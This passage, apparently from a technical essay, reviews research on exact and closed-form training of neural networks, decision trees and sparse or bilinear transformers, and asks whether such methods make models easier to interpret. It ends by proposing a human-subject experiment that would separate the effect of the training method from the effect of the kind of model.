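| −1 + ⅔·max(0, x + 2) | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| ⅓·max(0, x + 2) − ⅓·max(0, 1 − x) | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 − ⅔·max(0, 1 − x) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty rules out most of the scores that were previously possible at x = 7, but it still allows any score from 1 to 5. Each of these networks is easy to follow and is a global minimum, yet their scores differ when x is large. Pilanci cites a proof that the solution becomes unique if the penalty also covers the offsets. As with ridge regression on duplicated features, the designer gets a single answer by adding a preference among the solutions.

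With two features, each unit measures the distance to a line through two training examples. If those examples are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the unit is

max(0, (x₁ + x₂ − 1)/√2)

The unit outputs 2.12 for the input (2, 2), which is 2.12 from the line, and zero for (0, 0), which is on the other side. When inputs have d features, d training examples define the boundary, or d − 1 if the units have no offsets. Pilanci shows that in deeper networks, units in later layers measure the same kind of distance, but between the outputs of earlier layers.

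The formula is exact when the penalty is based on the absolute values of the weights, if we count the coordinate axes as extra training examples. For ordinary weight decay it is only nearly optimal, and the gap depends on whether the training examples point in enough different directions. For random data, getting the penalised loss within about 11% of the minimum takes on the order of 10,000 examples per feature.

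Pilanci says that these results allow a "fully transparent interpretation" of how deep networks build representations. They do give every hidden unit a precise meaning. Each unit is defined by the examples for which its output is zero, so people who interpret it by looking at the examples that make it most active, as they often do, will miss the ones that define it.

A precise meaning isn't always one a person can use, though. With two features, "how far this flat lies beyond the line through these two flats" is easy to picture. With 512 features, the same description refers to a hyperplane through about 512 training examples, and few people could say what that hyperplane separates. Pilanci has given every unit a meaning, but with many features that meaning isn't intuitive enough to satisfy Lipton's criterion of decomposability.

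The formula is also useful for networks that nobody has solved exactly. Pilanci's "polishing" starts from a network trained by a method related to SGD. For each hidden unit in a layer, it finds the training examples closest to the unit's boundary, moves the boundary to pass exactly through them, and then refits the next layer. Polishing made a network more accurate at telling aeroplanes from birds, and it improved a small language model trained on 650,000 characters of Wikipedia text when the model had enough units. Some of the gain may come from refitting the next layer. Still, after polishing, the units have the same geometric meaning as in an exact solution, although gradient training determined roughly where their boundaries lie.

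### Too many patterns to list

The convex problem needs a list of all the activation patterns, and that list grows very quickly with the number of features. For n training examples whose features have rank r (at most the number of features), the number of patterns is at most

2 × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, r − 1)]

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. With 1,000 examples, that is 2,000 patterns for two features, 999,002 for three and about 5 × 10²¹ for ten.

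Pilanci and Ergen call their method polynomial-time because, for data of a fixed rank r, its running time grows only as a power of the number of data points, n. They point out that image networks often use small filters covering 3 × 3 pixels, which limits the rank to nine. But the worst-case running time is proportional to (n/r)³ʳ, and for 1,000 image patches of rank nine this factor alone is about 10⁵⁵. For high-rank data the running time grows exponentially, and no algorithm can avoid that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

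The practical alternative is to draw some patterns at random and solve the convex problem for those alone. Pilanci and Ergen found that this often worked better than backpropagation. But the result is no longer the global minimum of the whole problem. It also depends on the draw, because different seeds give different problems to solve exactly, as with the classifier on random features in the first section.

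Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Geometric Algebra Methods for Convex Neural Networks*, write that listing every pattern becomes impossible once the number of features is moderately large. They instead sample patterns by choosing directions perpendicular to randomly chosen training examples, following Pilanci's formula. With two features, this makes every pattern equally likely. Drawing random directions and recording which examples each one turns on rarely finds patterns that only a narrow range of directions can produce. With two features and 1,000 random points, finding every pattern that way would take on the order of a million draws.

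Wang and colleagues compared the convex methods, using both kinds of sampling, with AdamW. The tasks included judging whether film reviews were positive, recognising abnormal heart recordings and telling handwritten zeros from ones. Each network had 50 hidden units and trained on between 200 and 2,000 examples. They tried four step sizes for AdamW and kept the best. Over five trials, test accuracy varied much less for the convex methods than for AdamW, especially with little data. The convex methods were also faster and, on some datasets, the most accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest that AdamW's results varied partly because its runs ended in different local minima or at other points where the loss is flat.

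This is good evidence that convex training makes a small network's accuracy more dependable, but it doesn't show that two runs produce the same network. Summers and Dinneen found that networks with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on a tenth of all images. The convex networks were also a slightly different kind of model because, to make the problem easier to solve, Wang and colleagues dropped the constraint that links each unit's pattern to its weights. The sampled direction therefore determines when a unit is on, and separate weights determine its output. For the film reviews, the inputs to every network came from a large language model trained by gradient descent, and solving the top layers exactly doesn't explain those inputs.

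### Solving one layer at a time

If each hidden unit had a known target output, training a layer would be an ordinary regression problem. The difficulty is that the data contain targets only for the last layer. O'Shea and Rajendran (2025), in *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection*, get round this by making up targets for the other layers. For a layer with inputs a and an example with label y, the targets are

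g(aQ) + g(yU)

where Q and U are matrices of random numbers, drawn before training and then left alone, and g is a simple function such as the sign, which is +1 or −1. The targets therefore mix information about the input with information about the label. Ridge regression finds the weights that best predict them, and the layer's outputs become the inputs for the next. One pass over the data per layer is enough, and on a set of clothing images, training was 66 times as fast as with backpropagation.

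Because we know how the label was encoded in the targets, we can try to recover it from the outputs. Suppose that, for one patient, the input part of a unit's target is +1, and the label part is +1 for disease and −1 for health. The target is then 2 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. If the trained unit outputs 1.8, subtracting the known input part leaves 0.8, which is close to the code for disease. Doing this for every unit in a layer gives that layer's prediction of the label. O'Shea and Rajendran warn that such readings may be useless if the regression fits its targets badly, but we can check the fit on the training data.

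Forward Projection did best when data were scarce. O'Shea and Rajendran measured performance by AUC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking. When trained on ten chest X-rays from each of three classes (healthy, viral pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia), Forward Projection had an AUC of 76.6% on new X-rays, compared with 59.7% for backpropagation. It also beat backpropagation on eye scans, and on both tasks it was the best method tested with up to 40 examples per class. Backpropagation did better on photographs of aeroplanes and cars with 50 to 100 examples per class. On the full set of small photographs that these came from, Forward Projection underfitted, meaning that it missed patterns even in its training data.

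The layer readings often made medical sense. On heart recordings, they peaked where the trace showed known signs of a heart attack, such as a raised or lowered ST segment, and stayed near zero for a healthy patient. O'Shea and Rajendran also ran a test that few papers on exact training attempt, comparing the readings with a doctor's marks of the relevant parts of 15 recordings from patients who had had heart attacks. The readings picked out the marked parts with an AUC of 61%. GradCAM, a common method that uses gradients to show which parts of an input raised a score, reached 59% on networks trained by backpropagation. On another measure, GradCAM was slightly ahead, at 0.55 to 0.52. With 15 recordings these differences mean very little, so the test provides no evidence that the exactly solved layers were clearer.

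Forward Projection's readability also depends less on the closed form than it may seem. O'Shea and Rajendran mention that gradient descent could fit the same targets, and a layer trained that way could be read the same way. The network isn't unique, since redrawing Q and U gives different targets and weights. Ridge regression solves each layer's problem exactly, but solving those problems is not the same as minimising the whole network's errors.

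*Deep Layer-wise Networks Have Closed-Form Weights*, by Wu, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), gives a formula for the weights of a whole network. Each column of a layer's weights is the sum of the layer's inputs over all the training examples of one class. The paper proves that, with enough layers and suitable settings, such a network comes as close as we like to the global optimum of a measure of how well it separates the classes. At that optimum, all training examples of a class are mapped to the same point.

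The weights are about as simple as possible, but the proof applies to any labels, as long as identical examples don't have different labels. If someone labelled photographs by tossing a coin, the network would still approach the optimum and separate the heads from the tails. So approaching this optimum doesn't show that the network has found anything meaningful in the data.

### Weights from counts

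Williams and Zhao (2023), in *Reducing the Need for Backpropagation and Discovering Better Optima with Explicit Optimizations*, derive a formula for a simple language model. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the K tokens before it. For each possible next token it adds up some weights to get a score, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Their formula for the weight linking input j to next token i is

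Uⱼᵢ = log Fⱼᵢ − ((K − 1)/K) · log(F₁ᵢ + F₂ᵢ + …)

where Fⱼᵢ counts how often j and i occur together in the training text.

If the model uses only one token, K is 1 and the weight is log Fⱼᵢ. Suppose "the" comes before "cat" three times and before "dog" once, and before nothing else. The weights are log 3 and log 1, and softmax turns them into probabilities of ¾ and ¼. These are exactly the frequencies in the text, and no other probabilities fit it better. The weights are also easy to read, since each is the logarithm of a count that anyone can check.

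The version that Williams and Zhao tested falls well short of this ideal. They measured it by perplexity. A perplexity of 85 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 85 equally likely tokens. These are the results on the training text, which had ten million tokens:

| What the model looks at | Formula alone | 32 passes from a random start | 32 passes starting from the formula |
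|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 85.4 | 51.4 | 40.1 |
| Two tokens, with separate weights for each position | 52.0 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Four tokens, with separate weights for each position | 40.3 | 24.6 | 20.7 |
| Four tokens, added together | 144.0 | 60.7 | 53.8 |

Further training cut the one-token model's training perplexity by more than half, so the formula's weights were not at a global minimum, or even close to optimal. A pair of tokens that never occurs has a count of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Williams and Zhao avoid this by mixing a little noise into the inputs, which departs from the ideal case, but it isn't clear that the noise accounts for the whole gap. They say the formula is only approximate for longer contexts.

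With a single layer and softmax, the loss is convex, so training from any start leads towards the same lowest loss if it runs long enough with suitable steps. Their claim that backpropagation alone cannot reach the better optima they found therefore can't be right in principle for these models. The difference between 51.4 and 40.1 shows that 32 passes from a random start were too few. The formula is still a useful starting point for training.

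The results on handwritten digits were similar. The formula alone classified 82.86% of test images correctly. Further training raised this to 92.57% and stopped after 23 passes, while training from a random start reached 91.68% and stopped after 93.

Before further training, a reader can trace a weight in the one-token model back to a count, but afterwards the weight is the original logarithm plus thousands of small corrections. The version computed from the formula is therefore easier to explain, but its predictions are much worse.

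### Exact classifiers on frozen features

A more practical approach is to solve only the last layer exactly. In *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization*, Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) recompute the last layer at every step with a version of the ridge formula, while gradient descent trains the layers below. This worked better than ordinary SGD on several regression tasks, but they prove that training can still converge to points that are not global minima.

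The local minimum of the one-unit network v·max(0, ux) in the first section is an example. As long as u is positive, changing it slightly doesn't affect the loss once v has adjusted. Gradient descent therefore leaves u unchanged, and the run stays at the worse solution even though its last layer is optimal for that u.

Analytic learning avoids the problem by taking its lower layers from a network already trained by gradient descent, freezing them, and fitting a classifier to their outputs with a formula. *CIFNet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2025) uses this to add new classes to an image classifier over time without retraining the whole network, which tends to overwrite what it learned about the old classes. A frozen ResNet-18 turns each picture into 512 numbers, and CIFNet computes each class's weights from them by a form of ridge regression. It keeps running totals so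 that it can add data later, much as recursive least squares does.

Dopico-Castro and colleagues prove that each of these regression problems has a unique solution, and they conclude that the same features always produce the same classifier. This is true only if the rest of the problem also stays the same. When new classes arrive, CIFNet fits their weights to the new pictures and up to 2,000 randomly chosen old examples that it has stored, and it leaves the weights of the old classes unchanged. The final classifier therefore depends on the order in which the classes arrived and on which examples CIFNet stored. Without the stored examples, final accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 59.6% to 24.7%.

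The main claims for CIFNet are efficiency and stability. This table compares it with ACIL and TagFex. ACIL is also an analytic method, but it first passes the frozen features through a random projection. TagFex keeps training the whole network by gradient descent. All three learned ten classes at a time.

| Method | Final accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Final accuracy, ImageNet-100 | Energy used, ImageNet-100 |
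|---|---|---|---|
| CIFNet | 59.6% | 81.0% | 0.26 kWh |
| ACIL | 67.1% | 88.5% | 0.20 kWh |
| TagFex | 69.3% | 73.3% | 15.36 kWh |

The energy figures leave out the original training of the frozen network, which Dopico-Castro and colleagues treat as already done. They have a fair point about stability. When classes arrived two at a time over 50 steps, ACIL's accuracy sometimes dropped by about 20 percentage points before recovering, while CIFNet's declined smoothly.

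Neither advantage makes the classifier's decisions easier to understand. For 100 classes, CIFNet has 51,300 exactly computed weights, but they act on features from a frozen network with about 11 million weights that came from gradient training. An auditor could show that feature 217 added 0.8 to a picture's score for "bicycle", and that its weight is optimal, without knowing what feature 217 responds to. To find out, the auditor would have to study the frozen network with the same tools used for any other network. Retraining that network from another seed would probably make feature 217 respond to something else.

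### The distance to the largest models

Exact methods have so far worked on much smaller problems than those that modern language models handle. These are some of the larger or more complete examples:

| Work | What the formula or convex solver determines | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, full list of candidate units | The whole network, with one hidden layer | 160 points with two features |
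| Wang and colleagues, sampled patterns | The weights, once the patterns are drawn | 50 hidden units, up to 2,000 examples |
| O'Shea and Rajendran | Each layer in turn, for random targets | About 2.8 million weights |
| Williams and Zhao | One layer, approximately | About 67 million weights |
| Dopico-Castro and colleagues | The last layer | 51,300 weights above 11 million frozen ones |

Researchers have applied influence functions to a 70-billion-parameter language model. That model is about a thousand times as large as the biggest of these, and it has many layers, while Williams and Zhao's has one. In the table, a solver finds a true global minimum for a whole network only in the example with 160 points.

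Language models are transformers, and their attention layers are another obstacle besides size. These layers set how much weight each earlier token gets, but the training data contain no targets for those weights. O'Shea and Rajendran applied Forward Projection to a small transformer, but only to tell two classes of pictures apart. Pilanci leaves attention layers to future research.

Williams and Zhao address attention in a second paper, *Explicit Foundation Model Optimization with Self-Attentive Feed-Forward Neural Units* (2023). They simplify the attention layer until they can derive a formula for it like the one for their single-layer model. But the formulas for the attention weights and the output weights depend on each other, so they guess one set of weights, calculate the other, and use the results as a starting point for ordinary gradient training. They trained about 250 small transformers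 this way, on a million tokens each, and report that the models were much better than those trained from random starting points. Since the finished weights still come from gradient training, they are as hard to interpret as those of any other transformer.

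## Does clarity come from the training method or from the kind of model?

The readable networks that exact methods have produced are mostly small, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the size made them readable. Some comparisons help separate these explanations by changing only the training method or only the kind of model. In the simplest comparison, SGD and the exact formula give the same weights, so neither model is easier to interpret.

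### When SGD and the formula agree

Suppose a least-squares problem has more weights than training examples, so that many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. As mentioned earlier, SGD that starts with every weight at zero and reaches a perfect fit ends at the shortest of these vectors. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, use this fact as their starting point. The proof has three steps:

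1. Each SGD update adds a multiple of one example's features to the weights. A run that starts at zero therefore always has weights of the form w = Xᵀa, where a holds one number per training example.
2. At a perfect fit Xw = y, so XXᵀa = y. If no example's features are a weighted sum of the others', XXᵀ has an inverse, and w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.
3. Let v be any other weight vector that fits perfectly. Then X(v − w) = 0, so (v − w)ᵀw = (v − w)ᵀXᵀa = 0. The difference between v and w is perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras ‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖². So v is longer than w.

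The formula in step 2 doesn't include the order of the data or the batch size, so neither affects the solution the run reaches. That solution is also the limit of the ridge solution as λ shrinks to zero.

For example, with one training point that has features (1, 3) and label +1, and a step size of 0.05, SGD moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.15), then to (0.075, 0.225), and approaches (0.1, 0.3). The formula gives (0.1, 0.3) at once. Neither model is easier to read than the other, and the proof makes SGD algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense, since we know where it ends.

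The conditions matter, though. In the two-point example, no weight fits both points, so SGD with a constant step never settled at 0.6. With duplicated features, starting at (1, 0) affected the final weights.

### Different optimisers, different solutions

The proof also depends on the form of the update. The adaptive optimisers Adam and AdaGrad divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of its past size. Their updates are therefore not multiples of the training examples, so step 1 fails.

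In the example with features (1, 3), the gradient for the second weight is always three times the gradient for the first. Adam's division cancels that factor, so both weights move by the same amount and end at (0.25, 0.25), which also fits the example perfectly. But a new input of (2, −1) gets a score of −0.1 from SGD's weights and 0.25 from Adam's, so the two models put it in opposite classes. A reader would also see three times as much weight on the second feature as on the first in SGD's model, but equal weights in Adam's.

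Wilson and colleagues prove that AdaGrad, Adam and a similar method, RMSProp, all behave this way when started at zero, if the data allow a perfect fit whose weights are all the same size and have the same signs as Xᵀy. Adam's answer therefore has a formula too. Both answers are global minima of the same loss, so a reader can't decide which to believe from the fact that a solution is optimal or has a closed form.

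They also built a classification problem in which this choice ruins the model. One feature is a copy of the label, +1 or −1, and two more are always 1. Every training example also has features of its own that are zero for all other examples, one if its label is +1 and five if it is −1. With six positive and four negative training examples, the weights on the shared features come out as follows:

| | Shortest solution (SGD) | AdaGrad |
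|---|---|---|
| Weight on the copy of the label | 0.756 | 0.25 |
| Weight on each constant feature | 0.087 | 0.25 |
| Score of a new positive example | 0.930 | 0.75 |
| Score of a new negative example | −0.582 | 0.25 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, but the one trained with AdaGrad classifies every new example as positive. Judging by its weights, a constant feature matters as much as a copy of the label.

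The lesson is not that plain gradient descent is always better. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied networks with one hidden layer on data where one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. Gradient descent learned to look only at the horizontal position x₁, so its rule is the sign of x₁. Adam used both coordinates and learned a bent boundary, for which they give the example

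sign(3x₁ + |x₂|)

They proved this for an idealised case, with unlimited data, fixed output weights and a version of Adam without momentum. They also proved that the bent rule makes fewer errors under some conditions on the clusters. Here gradient descent gives a rule that is easier to state but less accurate than Adam's. So the choice of optimiser can affect how readable a network is, even though neither is guaranteed to find a global minimum in networks generally.

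### Directions for concepts

Researchers who study language models often look for a direction in a network's internal activity that represents a concept, such as past tense. One way to find it is to take the average activity over examples with the concept and subtract the average over examples without it. This difference of means is a closed-form calculation. Another way is to train a logistic regression, called a probe, to detect the concept from the activity, which requires a step-by-step search.

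The difference of means and the logistic probe measure different things, so comparing them is not a clean test of a formula against gradient training. They differ in the same way as an activation pattern and a classifier's weights. If we treat the marker reading and sex of the four patients in the disease example as two activity values, and disease as the concept, the difference of means is (2, 0), while a logistic probe with a tiny ridge penalty points in the direction (1, −1).

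The difference of means shows where the disease is visible, while the probe shows how to detect it. If a reader found the difference of means clearer, that would be because of what it shows, not because it has a formula.

A fair comparison would use two methods to fit the same probe with the same loss and penalty. A logistic regression with a ridge penalty has only one minimum, so both methods would find the same direction if they ran long enough. For linear probes, then, any difference has to come from the objective, the data or a run that stopped early.

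### Optimal and greedy trees

Decision trees are a better test of whether the training method matters, because different methods build different trees. The usual method is greedy. It picks the question that best separates the classes, splits the data, and repeats this in each part without revising earlier choices.

Greedy choices can make a tree larger than it needs to be. In the earlier example of an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two switches is on, suppose the hall light happens to be on slightly more often when the alarm sounds. Neither switch helps predict the alarm on its own, so a greedy method tests the light first. It must then test both switches in each branch, which gives eight leaves. An exact search finds the four-leaf tree that tests only the switches.

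*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison so far, covering 109 real datasets. With the same limit on depth, optimal trees were more accurate on new data than trees from the standard greedy method, CART, by an average of 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large.

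They also generated data from known trees with eight leaves. With enough data, both methods classified new examples perfectly, but CART used 11 leaves and the exact method used eight. On a large dataset about electricity prices, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred.

Most comparisons of this kind change the objective along with the solver. Exact methods usually minimise the number of training errors, while CART minimises Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are in each leaf. Gini impurity suits CART's greedy search because it can register progress when a split leaves the number of errors unchanged. Suppose a split divides 30 positive and 70 negative examples into one group with 5 positives and 45 negatives and another with 25 of each. The tree makes 30 errors before and after the split, but the Gini impurity, weighted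 by group size, falls from 42 to 34.

Van der Linden and colleagues separated the effect of the solver from that of the objective by testing both solvers with the same range of objectives. CART did best with measures like Gini impurity, but the exact solver did significantly worse with them than when it minimised errors directly. Part of the advantage of optimal trees therefore comes from being able to use the objective people care about. But all but one version of the exact method still beat CART on error across a range of tree sizes.

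This is the best evidence that exact training can make a model clearer while the kind of model stays the same. But the paper used the number of leaves as a stand-in for interpretability and didn't test the trees on people. Many other trees may also be nearly as good as the smaller one. The benefit comes from a more thorough search, which found smaller trees, and not from repeatability, since CART also builds the same tree each time it runs on the same data, apart from ties. The more thorough search can be slow, and took more than two hours at depth four with 100,000 examples and 300 yes/no features.

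### Sparse networks trained by gradient descent

Designers can also make a network easier to interpret by restricting its form while still training it by gradient descent. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They used AdamW, but after every step they set all except the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

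To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on their training text.

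The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so anyone who understands the circuit would expect the model to make mistakes on long lists. Gao and colleagues found that it did, even in the complete network, and that long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because they used the explanation to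 predict an error that nobody had looked for.

Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they doubt that anyone will train frontier models this way. To explain circuits in detail, they chose three that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made the activity sparse instead of the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, they trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal at a time. To score a neuron, they had a language model describe the texts that activated it most, then use only that description to tell new texts that activated the neuron from texts that didn't.

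| Network | Score (guessing gives 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Sparse activity, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.866 |
| Dense, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.667 |
| Dense, 1,024 neurons per layer, same loss as the sparse model | 0.605 |

All these networks were trained with the same optimiser, random seed and data order, so the difference between 0.866 and 0.667 comes from the kind of model, not the training method. Because there was only one seed, we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs, but the gap is large. In a separate test on 15 prompts, 14 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept at least 95% of the model's confidence in its answer, and the median circuit size was 12 neurons.

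### A small circuit can still be wrong

Sparse networks are only partly readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many individual weights have a short description of when they matter. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. A rule counted as a good description if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. The rule also had to work on text the language model had not seen.

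In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed this test. The fairest comparison is between two other models with the same design, one sparse and one dense, in which 9.6% and 1.5% passed. Sparsity raised the share about sixfold, but about nine out of ten nonzero weights in that second sparse model still had no reliable description.

Circuits can also misdescribe the network they come from. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the circuit search could also find mechanisms that were not there. Drori searched for a circuit that answers "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a pattern no sensible text would teach. The search found one with about 30 nodes that gave those answers more than 95% of the time. A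 circuit for choosing correctly between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes.

Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used to find the circuit, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from Leo's gender or from the opposite of Mia's. The complete network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori repeated the search 100 times with different seeds, and 77 reached the target loss. Many of those found only the circuit that wrongly uses the second person's gender.

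The network was the same in all 100 searches, so an exact training method would not have fixed this. As with sparse autoencoders, the explanation depended on a random seed separate from the network's. Drori concludes that the method for finding circuits is flawed but leaves open whether sparse training itself is a good idea.

### Exact analysis of gradient-trained networks

Some networks allow an exact analysis even though SGD or Adam trained them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replaced the usual nonlinear step in a layer with a multiplication. Each hidden unit calculates two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. Every output of the layer is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which we can write as

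xᵀQx

where Q is a symmetric table with an entry for every pair. Linear algebra splits such a table into separate patterns, its eigenvectors. For example, if the output is x₁x₂, the split is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

so the output rises when the inputs agree in sign and falls when they differ.

This analysis also removes some of the differences between training runs that come from random initialization. One run might learn x₁ · x₂ and another 2x₁ · ½x₂. Their weights differ, but both have the same Q and therefore the same patterns.

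On handwritten digits, the most important pattern for each digit looked like a characteristic stroke or a typical example of the digit. This pattern was similar from run to run, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on the size of the network. Keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. In networks trained without added noise, the patterns put weight on stray pixels near the edge of the picture. Pearce and colleagues used this to design a mask by hand that made the network misclassify digits.

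In larger models, the method must be given the outputs to explain. For language models, Pearce and colleagues took these outputs from sparse autoencoders, which reintroduces features that depend on the random seed. The readable bilinear layers needed about 6% more data than the layers in current models to reach the same loss, but no more computing time.

Making the attention layers multiplicative as well turns nearly the whole transformer into a tensor network, a model built only from sums and products. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant*, trained versions with about 500 million parameters, and the one with both changes needed about 4% more batches of data than a normal transformer to reach the target loss. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better, partly because the training settings had been tuned for the normal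 design. Smaller versions did much worse.

These models also let us check whether two training runs learned the same function. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define a similarity that equals 1 only if one network's output is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's. It is the average product of the two outputs over normally distributed random inputs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. We can calculate it from the weights with a formula, without test data. The functions x₁x₂ and 2x₁ · ½x₂ have a similarity of 1, while x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² have a similarity of 0.

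They tried the formula on a network that read house numbers. After further training, the network called any picture with a small black diamond a 9. Comparing outputs on ordinary pictures did not reveal the change, but the formula did, and it traced the change to the 9s. So a closed form can help someone understand a network even if the weights did not come from one.

The designs differ widely in what they cost:

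| Design, all trained by gradient descent | Evidence of readability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Circuits about 16 times smaller at equal loss | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Sparse activity | Neuron score of 0.866, against 0.605 at equal loss | Eight times as many neurons |
| Bilinear layers | Similar main patterns in every run | About 6% more data |
| Tensor-network transformer | A formula for comparing two models | About 4% more data in one test |

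None of these studies measured whether people who had not built the models could use them to predict an output or find a fault.

### A test that separates method from model

The missing experiment would train the same kinds of model both exactly and by SGD and then ask people to work with the results. It is feasible on a small scale, and it could use these kinds of model:

- *A linear model with a ridge penalty and a few features.* This is a control. Both methods should give practically the same weights, so if participants do better with one version, something is wrong with the experiment.
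- *A network with one hidden layer.* The convex method can solve a small one exactly. With 100 examples and three features, it has at most 9,902 activation patterns to consider.
- *A decision tree.* Exact search can find the best tree, and methods such as GradTree train trees by gradient descent.
- *A bilinear layer with a single output.* The output xᵀQx is linear in the entries of Q, so ridge regression on products of pairs of inputs finds the best Q by formula. With 20 inputs there are 210 products. Gradient training would adjust the two sets of weighted sums instead.

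Both methods have to minimise the same objective. This is easy to get wrong in the bilinear case, because weight decay on the weighted sums differs from a ridge penalty on Q.

Comparing an exact solver with ordinary SGD would also mix up two properties, since the exact solution is both optimal and repeatable. Four training conditions can separate them:

| | Same model on every run | Different models on different runs |
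|---|---|---|
| Global minimum | Exact solver with a fixed rule for ties | Exact solver that picks at random among equally good solutions |
| No guarantee | SGD with a fixed seed | SGD with a new seed each time |

The top-right condition requires problems with more than one best solution, such as linear models with duplicated features and no penalty, or networks whose penalty excludes the offsets.

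The models should also match in accuracy and size. Otherwise participants might prefer a model because it is shorter, or trust it because it makes fewer mistakes. But matching for size would hide the benefit that van der Linden and colleagues found, that exact search produces smaller trees. The experimenters should therefore run the comparison twice, once with the number of leaves or hidden units held equal and once without restricting it.

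They should also train on many samples of data and use many seeds for each sample. Twenty samples with 20 seeds each would give 400 models for SGD with changing seeds, and 20 for an exact solver with no random choices. Each participant should see a model picked at random from these, so that one unusually clear or confusing model can't determine the result.

The experimenters could then measure four things:

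1. *Agreement between explanations.* How many of the most important features do two runs share? For bilinear models, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' formula would also show how close the functions are.
2. *Accuracy of tracing to data.* They would estimate the effect of removing groups of training examples, then remove them and retrain. For SGD with changing seeds, the true effect would be an average over many runs.
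3. *Predicting outputs.* Participants would study a model and then predict its answers to new inputs, including some unlike the training data.
4. *Finding planted faults.* The experimenters would corrupt part of the training data, for instance by raising the price of every flat with three bathrooms, and check that every model had learned the error. Participants would then try to find it.

A person who sees only one model can't benefit from its repeatability, so participants should return for a second session and work with a retrained version of the same model, without being told what has changed. Some would get a version retrained on the same data, and others one trained on a new sample.

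The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 60% of people find a planted fault in one condition and 70% in another, it takes about 360 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing four kinds of model in each of four conditions would then take almost 5,800 people, compared with 3,800 in the four experiments on flat prices. Giving each person several faults to find would reduce this number.

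### What the results would mean

The claim that exact solutions are easier to interpret would gain strong support if people did better with both exact conditions than with both SGD conditions, at equal size and accuracy, in every kind of model except the linear control. That would mean that being at a global minimum itself makes a model easier to interpret, even when the solver picks the minimum at random.

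If people understood the exact and SGD versions of each model equally well, but understood some kinds of model much better than others, that would be evidence against the claim that exactly solved models are easier to interpret. The work on sparse networks gives some reason to expect this result, because changing the design made a large difference even though the training method stayed the same. In that case, anyone who wanted a readable model would do better to focus on its design.

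If the two conditions in the left-hand column did equally well and beat the two on the right, but only in the second session, then repeatability alone would matter. Fixing the seed would then bring the same benefit as an exact solution with almost no extra effort. The participants who got a model trained on a new sample would provide a further check. For them, an exact solver with a suitable penalty might still have an advantage, because a fixed seed doesn't stop small differences in the data from growing during training.

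The exact versions might also be clearer only when model size was allowed to differ between methods. Their clarity would then come from being smaller, and any method that found equally small and accurate models would do just as well, whether or not it could prove them optimal.

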